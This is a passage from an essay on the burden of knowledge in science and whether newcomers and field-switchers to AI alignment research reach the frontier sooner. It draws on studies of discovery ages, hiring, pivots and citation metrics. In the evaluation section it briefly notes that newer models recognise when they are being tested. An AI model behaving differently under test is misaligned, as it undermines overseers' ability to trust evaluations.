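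Jones tested this on about 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The patents did not give inventors' ages, so he found ages for about 55,000 of them by matching names and zip codes to a website of public birth records. He treated the age at first patent as a sign of when training ended. This age rose by 0.66 years per decade, or 6.6 years per century, which is similar to his estimate for laureates and great inventors.

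To measure breadth, he looked at inventors who worked alone and checked whether the next patent they applied for, within three years, was in a different one of the patent office's 414 technology classes. Inventors became less likely to switch, and he interpreted the trend as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. Meanwhile, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.

If an inventor trains for 10 years, and a successor a decade later trains for 10.66 years and learns an area 6% narrower, then the frontier is about 13% further away for the successor, measured as training time divided by breadth. The 10-year figure is made up, and the rate of switching is only a stand-in for breadth, but both trends increase $D$.

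This is the best evidence that the later start reflects real learning, but the website matched only about a quarter of the inventors whose zip codes he had, and they were not a random sample. Growing specialisation could also have other causes. In a larger research workforce, people can specialise because they can easily find colleagues who know the rest, and employers may keep people on the work they were hired for.

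The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technology categories, regardless of the field's depth. Jones measured depth by tracing each patent's citations back through the earlier patents it built on and counting those earlier patents. The similar starting ages at first seem to contradict the theory, because if a growing stock of knowledge delays people, they should start later in fields with more to know. But inventors in deeper fields were more specialised and worked in larger teams. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, about twice as many as patents for amusement devices.

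His explanation is that people choose their field as well as their training. They crowd into fields that are easy to learn or full of opportunities until competition makes those fields no more rewarding than others. Because the expected rewards are then equal, people are willing to spend about the same time on education in every field, so those who choose a deeper field learn a smaller part of it. Education can still lengthen in all fields over time.

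That is plausible, but the ages are similar partly because of his method. To be reasonably sure of finding people's real first patents, Jones counted only inventors whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35. An average within that range can hardly be far from 30. He got similar results with other age ranges, but any range this narrow will hide some of the difference between fields, and probably some of the trend over time.

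Citations offer another measure of accumulated knowledge. Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers in each field each year and calculated the average age of the work they cited, compared with papers in other sciences. When the leading papers relied on older work, laureates tended to be older too. This held even in physics during the years of quantum mechanics, when discoverers temporarily became younger and the leading papers cited newer work. Citing older work is only a loose sign that people have more to learn, but it probably has something to do with training.

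### Jobs, retirement and grants

Universities have also changed whom they employ and for how long. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, used old directories to follow the members of US chemistry departments. The members' average age rose from 39 in 1965 to 53 in 2005.

A simulation began with 3,250 chemists. In each decade, some of them left at the rates seen in the directories for their age, and departments hired a realistic number of new people of realistic ages. Any of these factors could be held at its 1960s level to see how much of the ageing disappeared. The table shows how much of the ageing the simulation reproduced when only some of the factors changed.

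| What changed after the 1960s | Share of the ageing reproduced |
|---|---|
| Number of people hired for each one who left | 55% |
| Age of new faculty | 26% |
| Retirement | 6% |
| Hiring and retirement | 82% |
| Hiring and age of new faculty | 80% |
| Retirement and age of new faculty | 30% |

In the 1960s, when federal money was plentiful and the baby boomers were reaching college, departments hired three chemists for every one who left. The ratio fell to 1.4 in the 1970s and below one in the 1980s, and the large group hired in the 1960s aged together. The United States abolished mandatory retirement for professors in 1994, just as that group was approaching retirement age. Retirement therefore matters much more in combination with the hiring pattern than it does by itself.

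Demography is also the main reason the wider scientific workforce has aged. In a study of US scientists since 1993, which the blog Nintil quotes, Blau and Weinberg attributed most of the recent ageing to the baby boomers, 8% to later retirement and 13% to the ageing of workers in general. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* also gives demographics as the main cause and later retirement as a significant one.

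Fons-Rosen and colleagues present slow hiring as an alternative to the burden of knowledge, and it convincingly explains why professors are old. It challenges the finding that people start their careers later much less. Jones removes the effect of the population's age before he estimates when careers begin, so the 82% does not apply to his eight-year delay. The average age of newly hired chemists rose from 32 to 36 in forty years, which is faster than his estimate for the century.

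But slow hiring may have caused some of that later entry. In the 1960s, about one in five chemistry graduate students joined the faculty of a research-intensive university, compared with about one in twenty by 2015. When jobs are that scarce, a candidate who spends two more years publishing papers has an advantage over one who doesn't, even if both already know enough to run a laboratory. The 26% that the simulation assigns to age at entry may therefore include time spent waiting for a job as well as time spent learning.

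Each new generation of chemists also published more papers than the one before it had at the same age. This held after the authors adjusted for general changes in publishing over time, and when they divided credit for each paper among its co-authors. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing knowledge makes each generation less productive, although paper counts are a poor guide to great discoveries. The authors suspect that universities were choosing from better candidates or that training had improved.

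Waiting for research grants also delays scientists. The average age at which scientists received their first R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016, according to Nintil. Clancy reports that young scientists held 18% of these grants in 1983 but about 3% by 2010. Biologists may well have made discoveries in someone else's laboratory before then, but they usually need a first major grant to pursue their own ideas.

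Nintil found little sign of age discrimination in grant applications. Success rates differ mainly between new and established applicants, and nearly 16% of the new applicants were over 55. Newcomers of any age have to learn what reviewers like, and reviewers may also rely on reputation, which is hard to build without a grant. Someone who switches fields at 45 could therefore face the same problem as a 28-year-old.

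Jones considers a version of this argument in which research has become more expensive, so scientists need a longer apprenticeship to show funders that they are reliable. He replies that economics laureates also made their discoveries at later ages, though they had little need for large grants. But longer training can also help economists compete for university jobs, so his reply answers the argument about grants but not a broader one about credentials.

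The patent data are better evidence against the academic explanations. The age at first patent rose for every type of patent owner that Jones examined, including companies, whose engineers don't need a professorship or a government grant. Blocked university careers therefore cannot fully explain the rise, although credentials may still play a part because companies may insist on degrees.

Longer lives are also an unlikely cause. People who expect to live longer might study longer, since they have more years to use what they learn. But an American boy who reached the age of 10 in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and people produce little great work after that age. Education might also have become less efficient, but Jones points out that it would have to be far less efficient to explain an eight-year delay.

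The trend has not always been upwards. Between 1600 and 1899, as science gradually became a profession, it became a little easier to make a significant discovery when young, though middle-aged and older scientists continued to make important discoveries. Knowledge was accumulating then too, so better institutions can evidently offset some of the burden of having more to learn.

### How much of the delay a new field could avoid

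Even if a field could reverse the whole twentieth-century rise in age, it would not get great work from most teenagers. On Jones's curve for 1900, careers began at about 23 and peaked at about 30. A 27-year-old, the median age of MATS fellows in January 2026, would already be doing research and be about three years from the peak. On the curve for 2000, the same person is about four years short of the average start and more than ten years from the peak. Reversing the rise would therefore save eight to ten years at most.

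The part of the rise that came from an aging workforce didn't delay any individual scientist, so alignment can't save time by avoiding it. A new field with a young workforce will have young discoverers, but a young workforce doesn't by itself lead anyone to make a discovery sooner. Fast hiring does help in another way, because people who are ready to do research don't have to wait for someone to retire. Alignment is hiring fast now, much as chemistry was in the 1960s.

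Comparing the two groups Jones studied gives a rough estimate of how much the need for academic jobs and grants delays researchers. The start of a career moved about eight years later per century for the great innovators and 6.6 years later for ordinary inventors, many of whom never needed an academic post. If academic obstacles explain the whole gap, avoiding them would save between one and two years. The real saving could be smaller, because the groups come from different periods and the patent-based figure for inventors is probably too low. It could be larger for someone who would otherwise spend years in postdoctoral posts after they had stopped learning anything useful there.

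Dropping the doctorate as a requirement might save more time. Undoing the four-year rise in graduation age would save four years if people learned nothing in the extra time, or about one year if the association Jones and Weinberg found is a fair guide. The lower figure seems more likely for someone who would have spent the doctorate doing relevant research under a good supervisor, and the higher one for someone who would have spent it on an unrelated subject. Many alignment organisations already accept people without doctorates, so the field is probably saving some of this time already.

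The remaining cause is the time needed to learn, which a funder cannot remove by changing the rules. According to Nintil, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that science agencies can do very little if the burden of knowledge is behind the trend. Nintil replies that academic learning wastes a lot of time on finding the right things to study, and suggests continually updated reviews and better tools for memorising. Jones also thinks that faster teaching could offset the growth of knowledge, although he suspects there is a limit to how quickly people can absorb information.

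A field can also divide up the knowledge. Someone who learns one technique thoroughly can be useful long before they understand the whole subject, if their colleagues know the rest. Hoff, Mazor and Faggin showed how well this can work when they developed the microprocessor. But they also needed an idea worth building, so this approach would work less well if everyone on the team were a new specialist.

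Finally, people entering alignment might have less to learn than people entering older sciences. In Jones's patent data, inventors in fields with less to learn started at about the same age as inventors in other fields, but they knew a larger part of their field and needed fewer colleagues. If alignment follows the same pattern, newcomers may take about as long to train as in other fields but understand more of the field when they finish, unless they stop training sooner because they expect short timelines.

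## Whether a new field lets newcomers and switchers reach the frontier sooner

One reason to expect alignment to escape the usual delay is that there is little to learn in a young field. The best historical support comes from physics in the early twentieth century, when the age at which people made major discoveries fell for about a generation before rising again.

### Physics during the quantum revolution

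Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share of prizewinning physics done by age 30 rose from about a fifth before 1905 to a peak of 31% in 1923. The share done by age 40 rose from 60% to a peak of 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such peak.

The years when physicists made their discoveries young coincide with the development, between about 1900 and 1927, of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms. Werner Heisenberg developed one of its first complete versions at 23, two years after nearly failing his doctoral exams because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism. He did not seem especially young, since Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their own prizewinning work at 25 and 26.

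Jones and Weinberg think a revolution reduces how much people must learn. Physicists faced a small set of new puzzles that the old theory could not solve, so years spent mastering that theory helped them little. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that leading physicists of the time mostly cited recent work, which suggests that older scientists "didn't have any advantage". Once the new theory was settled, physicists refined and extended it, and each generation again had more to learn than the last. Jones finds that ages at discovery in physics were lowest in the late 1920s and have risen since, and that ages at PhD followed a similar pattern.

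Jones and Weinberg followed individual physicists through their careers and found that established researchers also turned towards recent work, most strongly around 1920. This suggests that the shift didn't come only from young people entering physics and citing recent papers. The growth of theory explains part of the change in discoverers' ages, since theorists tend to make discoveries earlier and theory reached 46% of prizewinning contributions in 1933. But discoverers became younger, and later older, among both theorists and experimenters.

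This is still one episode, and the data include only 182 physics laureates for the whole century. The peak for work done by age 30 could plausibly fall anywhere between 1905 and 1942. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified the cause, and they say scientific institutions or the size of the profession may have played a part. Jones also argues that revolutions of this kind must be rare if rising ages reflect accumulating knowledge.

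Even when young scientists' share of prizewinning work was at its peak, more than two-thirds of that work came from people over 30. The young discoverers were usually well educated too. Dirac and Einstein both studied for years and built directly on existing physics. A revolution might let a well-trained 25-year-old compete with a 50-year-old professor, but that doesn't mean an untrained 25-year-old could.

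### Machine learning after AlexNet

Deep learning is a more recent case and much closer to alignment. In December 2012, a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. Such networks, which most machine-learning researchers had considered impractical, dominated the field within a few years.

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied researchers who were already working in machine learning when deep learning took off. On average, these researchers had been active for more than a decade by then. The study covered 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine-learning conferences of the time, and tracked their papers at those conferences from 2003 to 2022.

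Bao and colleagues measured persistence by comparing each researcher's papers in a given year with that researcher's earlier ones. A language model trained on scientific documents converted titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to papers with similar meanings. To compare a long publication record fairly with one or two new papers, the team drew random samples that made the two sets the same size, calculated the similarity, and repeated both steps 1,000 times. The resulting scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged about 41. Someone who used deep learning on a problem they had previously studied by other means would count as moving.

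They measured impact by how highly a researcher's papers ranked in citations among all papers at the same conference that year. They compared each researcher's impact in one year with that person's impact in other years, and adjusted for recent performance and for the number, status and familiarity of co-authors.

After 2012, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. Before then, persistence was not measurably associated with citations. The citation disadvantage was close to zero until 2015 and largest in 2022, so in 2014 a researcher's citations would have given them little reason to change direction.

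Papers on fashionable topics attract more citations whether or not they are better. When Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, about a fifth of the penalty disappeared. We can't tell from citations how much of the remaining penalty reflects differences in research quality rather than the tastes of reviewers and readers.

The evidence that staying close to earlier work raises output is stronger than the evidence that it lowers impact. In a separate comparison of 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Persistent researchers also scored higher when Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank. But researchers who moved further from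 their old work were more likely to have a year in which their papers ranked in the top tenth. Moving therefore looks more attractive if a field needs a few very good ideas than if it needs a steady supply of competent papers.

Researchers published only slightly more papers as their careers went on, and their citation rank hardly changed. Success did more than academic age to keep them in the same line of research. They changed direction less after a productive year and when working with long-standing collaborators. If the same is true of people who might switch to alignment, a funder should worry less about a candidate's age than about how much successful work the candidate would have to give up.

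All of these researchers had published before 2013, so the study does not test whether complete newcomers did better than insiders. But a shift like this can favour people who have spent years on an unpopular idea at least as much as it favours the young. A small group of insiders seems to have had a large head start. When ICLR, a deep learning conference, began in 2013, only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted papers to it, yet they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and more than three-quarters of the accepted papers. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the conference, had worked on neural networks for decades. Less experienced researchers were somewhat more likely than their seniors to disappear from ICML and NeurIPS after the shift.

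### What it costs to change fields

The researchers Bao and colleagues studied moved within machine learning. A biologist or lawyer who enters alignment makes a longer move, and the evidence on longer moves is less encouraging.

Hill and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), found that research has less impact the further scientists move from their previous work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hill's team also found support for the explanation that scientists' expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to their old field. An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research papers, praised the data in an earlier version of Hill's paper but thought the paper neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that changes in journals' preferences or the timing of rewards might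 explain some of the penalty.

This penalty was found for a different kind of move than the one that helped researchers after AlexNet. Machine-learning researchers who took up deep learning were moving with their whole field, and their colleagues soon wanted to read about it. A scientist who enters an unfamiliar field in ordinary times has to compete with people who have been there for years. Alignment might resemble either case. Some of the penalty also matters less to a funder than to the person who moves, because a switcher without a reputation in alignment may get fewer citations for work that is just as sound. Missing expertise is more serious, because it can make the result wrong.

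People who switch before they have established a career might avoid most of these disadvantages. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 171,347 applications for doctoral study at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the doctorate. The team measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the words used in research abstracts from each.

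The average switch reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. This effect is small, about the same as that of a 0.06 drop in an applicant's undergraduate grade average. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of it, though that estimate is uncertain. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average switch were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. They published about as much as other students, and their papers drew about as many citations. Switchers were no more likely to be among the most successful, which gives little support to the hope that outsiders bring rare, brilliant ideas.

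Selection complicates the comparison of enrolled students. The university may have admitted only the most promising switchers, in which case the comparison understates how much switching sets people back. People who like novelty may also be more likely both to switch subjects and to drop out. Still, the results are fairly reassuring, since they are consistent with switchers needing some extra time and then doing research of ordinary quality. The extra time might be shorter in alignment, where nobody has to pass required courses before starting.

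Money may not persuade many people to switch. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic even when substantial grants are available for the new one. This is a problem for any plan that depends on attracting established researchers, and it suggests funders should start with people whose work is already close to alignment.

Research communities still gain from outsiders. Physicists brought quantitative methods to biology and helped launch molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists think about decisions. Outsiders also tend to move into a field after one of its star scientists dies. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that their additional papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Famous researchers may therefore discourage good newcomers just by being there, which could matter in a field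 as small as alignment.

Senior geologists adopted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, faster than their juniors did. Bao and colleagues suggest that broad experience may have helped them, or that they had less to lose late in their careers. Their faster adoption runs counter to the claim that young scientists accept innovations more quickly, which the philosopher K. Brad Wray lists in *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent* among the supposed advantages of youth. The case shows that senior people can be willing to take up new ideas, but not how soon they become useful, because accepting a theory is easier than contributing to it.

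### What different kinds of alignment work require

Applying these cases to alignment takes some guesswork, because the field contains several kinds of work and each needs different knowledge.

A researcher who runs experiments on AI models has to write code, train or prompt a model, and tell a real effect from a chance result. Much of the practical knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. Tricks for getting a particular model to behave may be useless on its successor, so a newcomer who learns the current tools is not far behind someone who learned the tools of 2023. Skill in designing experiments lasts much longer. If a model gives a false answer that pleases the user, the cause might be a tendency to flatter users or a lack of knowledge, and the researcher needs a comparison that separates the two. An experimental psychologist has spent years designing such comparisons, which a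 good 22-year-old programmer may never have done.

Interpretability requires linear algebra and a detailed understanding of how information moves through a neural network. It is probably the area of alignment in which a newcomer can reach the frontier fastest, given Nanda's short timetable for learners and how quickly methods go out of fashion.

Nanda himself is a good example. In 2022, within about a year of starting in the area, he worked out how a small neural network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The network represented the numbers as waves and combined them using rules from trigonometry. Nanda had a mathematics degree and had already worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, so he wasn't starting from nothing. He also chose a network small enough to check his explanation thoroughly, which someone trying to explain a whole commercial language model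 cannot do.

Theory is more like an older science. It draws on subjects such as probability, game theory and the theory of computation, which take years to learn. A correct proof stays correct, but it can become less relevant. For example, a theorem about an ideal agent with one fixed goal may have little bearing on the AI systems in use in 2030. Experienced mathematicians and computer scientists already have most of the technique, so they should have a bigger advantage here than in interpretability.

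Scott Aaronson, a well-known theorist of quantum computing, had a new method to present within months of switching to AI safety. He took leave from the University of Texas in 2022, at 41, to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That November he described a way to watermark AI-written text in a public lecture. Language models choose each word partly at random. His method replaced the random choices with ones that look random to a reader but that anyone with a secret key can recognise.

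Aaronson's project aimed to prevent misuse, so it falls outside alignment in the narrow sense. It was also well defined and drew on ideas about randomness and cryptography that he had known for years. A switcher can probably contribute quickly when someone has already found a problem like that. In much of alignment theory, the hard part is still deciding what the mathematical problem should be, and an expert from another field may spend a long time proving things about the wrong one.

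Evaluation, which means testing what models can do and how they tend to behave, depends most on knowledge from outside AI. A biologist can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a dangerous virus, and a security specialist can judge whether the model could break into a company's network. Individual tests go out of date quickly, because newer models get nearly everything right or recognise that they are taking a test, but biology and computer security change more slowly. An expert who has never trained a model could be useful within weeks if a colleague handles the software, whereas a beginner would need years to acquire the same expertise. Beginners can still do much of the work of building and running tests.

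### How alignment differs from the earlier cases

A field can be young because few people have tried it, or because the people who tried it made little progress. Either way, a newcomer has little to read. In a neglected field, there may be useful results nobody has looked for, and a bright beginner might find one in months. In a hard field, the same beginner reaches the frontier quickly but then gets stuck. The burden of knowledge concerns only how much people must learn to reach the frontier, not how hard it is to make progress from there.

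Alignment probably has both many unexplored questions and a central problem on which researchers are stuck. About 600 full-time researchers is few for such a broad subject, and every new model makes new experiments possible. But after two decades of work, Yudkowsky still knows of no solution he trusts. The rapid growth in safety papers doesn't show progress on the central problem, because researchers who are stuck on it can still publish many papers on easier ones.

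Physicists and machine-learning researchers could also quickly find out who was right. Physicists could compare a new theory with the light that atoms emit, and anyone could count AlexNet's mistakes. Such tests can let an unknown researcher with a strange idea win an argument. As Yudkowsky worried, alignment has no such test for methods meant to control far more capable AI, so experience and reputation are likely to count for more there.

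Quantum mechanics also made some older physics less useful to researchers, but alignment hasn't done the same to machine learning, which most alignment work depends on. A complete beginner therefore has to learn a good part of machine learning, an older and fast-growing field, as well as alignment. A 35-year-old machine-learning researcher has already done most of this learning, so the newness of alignment helps that kind of switcher more than it helps a student.

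Any advantage a new field gives newcomers and switchers may not last. In physics, it faded once researchers agreed on a theory and began to build on it. If alignment research accumulates in the same way, someone who starts in 2028 will have more to learn than someone who starts now. If new kinds of AI keep making old results obsolete, later newcomers will have less to catch up on, but people training today will have to start again.

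## Whether young researchers do better work, or different work

People who call science a young person's game may think young researchers are more able, or that they do a different kind of work, which is more likely to overturn old ideas. Or they may only have noticed that many successes come early, which could happen just because researchers make a lot of attempts at that age.

A funder who believed young researchers were more able would hire them for almost everything. If success depends on the number of attempts, it makes more sense to help good researchers of any age try more things. If younger and older researchers do different kinds of work, the best mix of ages depends on which kind alignment needs more of.

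### Early success without superior ability

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each of their papers drew in its first ten years. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, which looks like an early peak in ability.

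The team then shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers but kept the publication dates. The most-cited papers followed the same pattern of timing in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. So a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper. John Fenn won one for work he did late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

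Suppose a physicist writes 50 papers: 20 in the first decade of her career, 15 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth. If each paper is equally likely to be her best, there is a 40% chance that her best comes in the first decade and a 10% chance that it comes in the last. She is just as good in her last decade but writes less, so someone who saw only the dates of such best papers would wrongly conclude that physicists get worse with age. Physicists who leave the field have the same effect on the average, because they stop publishing. This explains part of the drop after 20 years in the real data.

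Sinatra and colleagues describe the citations to a paper, $c$, with a short formula:

$$c=Q\,p$$

Here $p$ is the potential of the project, which is drawn by luck from the same distribution for everyone. $Q$ is a personal factor that describes how much a scientist makes of a given project. With an idea whose potential is 10, a researcher with a $Q$ of 5 gets 50 citations and one with a $Q$ of 2 gets 20. But the second researcher would get 60 from an idea with a potential of 30.

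$Q$ hardly changed with time. The team calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers, and for 95% of the physicists the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Extra papers helped researchers with a high $Q$ most. Doubling the number of papers added about seven citations to the best paper of someone with a $Q$ of 1.2, but more than 50 for someone with a $Q$ of 10. It takes about 20 papers to estimate a person's $Q$ to within 10%, so the formula can't help a fellowship choose among applicants who have published nothing.

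If the rule is right and a first paper is as likely as a thirtieth to be someone's best, then great work is rare at 27 mainly because young people have made few attempts, and more experience wouldn't make each attempt much better. That would be encouraging for alignment. However, an experienced colleague often chooses the problem for a young scientist's early papers. Wilczek shared the prize with his coauthor and doctoral adviser, David Gross. The rule also held when Sinatra and colleagues looked only at single-author papers, which weakens this objection, though an adviser can shape a paper without being an author.

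### Hot streaks

A scientist's successes tend to come closer together than they would by chance. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied 20,040 scientists and found that a person's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in a random order. In a career of 50 papers, that raises the probability from 4% to about 6%.

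A simple model accounts for this clustering. In it, each scientist has a usual level of performance, rises above it at some random point, stays there for a while and then falls back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had only one. It typically lasted about 3.7 years. Their papers were cited more during a streak, but they didn't publish more of them. The streak was as likely to begin with a late paper as with an early one.

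Someone who will write a fifth of their lifetime's papers in the next five years therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of starting their streak in that time, whether they are 25 or 50. A funder with short timelines might do better to look for people whose work has recently become unusually good than to select by age. But Liu and colleagues identify streaks from citations, and some streaks may just be one good idea that led to several papers.

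### Whether the quality of work falls with age

The random-impact rule does not hold for American professors on the path to tenure, who after a fixed period either get a permanent post or leave. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, tracked 12,611 of them from five years before tenure to five years after. The professors tended to publish their most-cited paper of those years before tenure. Comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule.

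Professors' publication rates rose steeply until about the year of tenure and then broke sharply from that trend. This happened whether they won tenure six years after the doctorate or fourteen, so tenure seems to matter more than age. After tenure, about two-thirds of them took up at least one new topic, and their work became more unusual, but fewer of their papers reached the top 5% by citations. Young alignment researchers on one-year grants probably feel much the same pressure as professors without tenure, which may lead them to produce visible results quickly and avoid risky projects.

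The evidence for a real decline is stronger in biomedicine. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues analysed 5.6 million articles and concluded that research quality falls steadily over a career. They argue that other researchers missed the decline because weaker scientists stop publishing. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* describes the same pattern, in which the least innovative young scientists tended to drop out while the most important ones were still publishing 20 or 30 years later.

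This kind of selection can hide a decline. Suppose ten people start research. Five of them average 30 citations per paper and the other five average 10, so the group averages 20. Twenty years later, the weaker five have left and the stronger five have slipped to 24. The group's average has risen from 20 to 24, even though the people who stayed have got worse.

Yu's result conflicts with a constant $Q$. Sinatra and colleagues compared each physicist's papers with that person's other papers, so the departure of weaker colleagues could not have produced their result in the way just described. But they mostly studied people who kept publishing for 20 years. A physicist whose work deteriorated badly after ten years may have stopped publishing and so been left out of the sample. The conflict may also reflect a difference between the two fields.

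Whether younger inventors do better work than older ones depends on the measure. *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2023) found that older solo inventors' patents cited more earlier patents and scored higher for originality, but received fewer citations from later patents and scored lower for disruption. This fits the psychological findings on which Kaltenberg and colleagues base their expectations, that as people age they gain knowledge from experience but process new information more slowly.

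Researchers' average paper probably gets somewhat worse with age in biomedicine and stays about as good in physics. Neither result supports the idea that ten more years of experience make a researcher's own papers much better, which counts against the view that research judgement takes that long to develop. But citations don't measure all the benefits of judgement, such as when a senior researcher persuades junior colleagues to drop a hopeless project.

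### New combinations and disruption

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a study in *Science* of how the kind of work scientists do changes as they age. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that they followed 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020.

They used two measures of creativity. A paper is novel if it connects areas of research that earlier work had not connected. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, for example, cited a rival proposal that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had published the same year, and soon made that proposal obsolete.

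As scientists' academic age rose, their work became more novel but less disruptive. Co-authors Wu and Evans don't entirely agree about how bad this is. Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that "aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently", because they know more things to combine. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

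The work that scientists cite also gets older, by about a month for each year of their careers. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first paper. Someone 20 years further into a career therefore cites work that is about 20 months older on average. That difference hardly matters in mathematics, but it could matter a good deal in the faster-moving parts of alignment.

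In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier version of the research, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found that the average age of the work scientists cited rose from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career. The rise was faster among scientists who succeeded early and slower among those who changed institution, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors, so a researcher may be able to limit it.

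The study's evidence that older scientists resist new ideas is weaker. It used a language program to classify 236 million citations and counted a citation as critical if the program labelled it "contrast or compare". A scientist who compares her results with a newer paper's would therefore look much like one who attacks the paper.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya reached a similar conclusion about new ideas without using citations. Their program found common words and short phrases in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers and checked when each first appeared. Scientists were significantly more likely to use recent ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) adds that the analysis covered more than 20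 million papers, and that senior researchers were more likely to work in hot areas when they were supervising someone younger. This is good evidence that young scientists take up new ideas sooner, but using a new idea is much easier than overturning an old one.

The rise in novelty may also partly explain the fall in disruption. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that more novel papers tend to be less disruptive. A paper that connects two existing areas usually gives people more reason to cite the earlier work in both. If scientists make more such connections as they age, their disruption scores will fall even if they are no more attached to old ideas than before.

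### How the disruption index works

The *Science* study measures disruption with the disruption index, which sorts later papers into groups by what they cite:

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

$N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. $N_j$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. $N_k$ is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, when every later paper that cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when no later paper cites the references.

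Imagine a paper that proposes a new way to detect when a language model is lying, and cites five earlier papers on the subject. Over the next ten years, 10 papers cite it and ignore those five, 4 cite it together with at least one of them, and 26 cite only the older papers. Its score is

$$D=\frac{10-4}{10+4+26}=0.15$$

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give an example that makes this score look odd. Suppose only three later papers cite a paper, and one of them also cites that paper's references while the other two don't. If no other papers cite those references, the paper's score is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. That is more than twice the score of the paper on lying, which drew 14 citations and might have changed how people work.

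They also used the *Science* study's data to rank countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%. India was 26th and China 66th, although the *Science* study cites both as examples of young scientific workforces that produce disruptive work. Researchers in Iraq, Nigeria and China have nearly the same average academic age, so youth can't explain the gap between these three countries.

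Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may instead reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged about 2,600 authors, compared with about 40,000 for the ten lowest. The table doesn't show that scientists in Baghdad and Lagos have the most revolutionary ideas, so it is not a reason for alignment funders to recruit mainly there.

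The ranking is a strong argument against using the index to compare countries, but a weaker one against the finding on age, which also rests on following the same people. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of producing a paper in the top 10% for disruption fell sharply with career age in all seven fields. Differences between countries don't explain this decline, because it occurred within the same scientists' careers. But their citing habits could have changed for other reasons. For instance, a senior author may know more of the literature and cite well-known work that later authors cite too. Larrègue and Gingras are right that a change in citations doesn't by itself show whether the ideas became less original.

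Steimer reports that the *Science* paper also checks its patterns against the text of papers, reviews and several natural experiments, so its case doesn't depend wholly on the index. One experiment used the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994, after which scientists in the United States began to cite slightly older work than those in Britain. Larrègue and Gingras find this unconvincing because the difference was statistically significant in only two years, when it was about 0.3 years, and the age of cited work had been rising in both countries long before 1994. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none scores higher than the United States.

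### What counts as disruption

Evans himself has given another reason to reinterpret the index. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, divide citations by how researchers seem to be using the paper they cite. If researchers also cite later papers that build on it, they are treating it as a foundation. If they also cite its sources, they are treating it as an extension of older work. If they cite neither, they are probably just using it as a tool, which Fang and Evans call generalisation.

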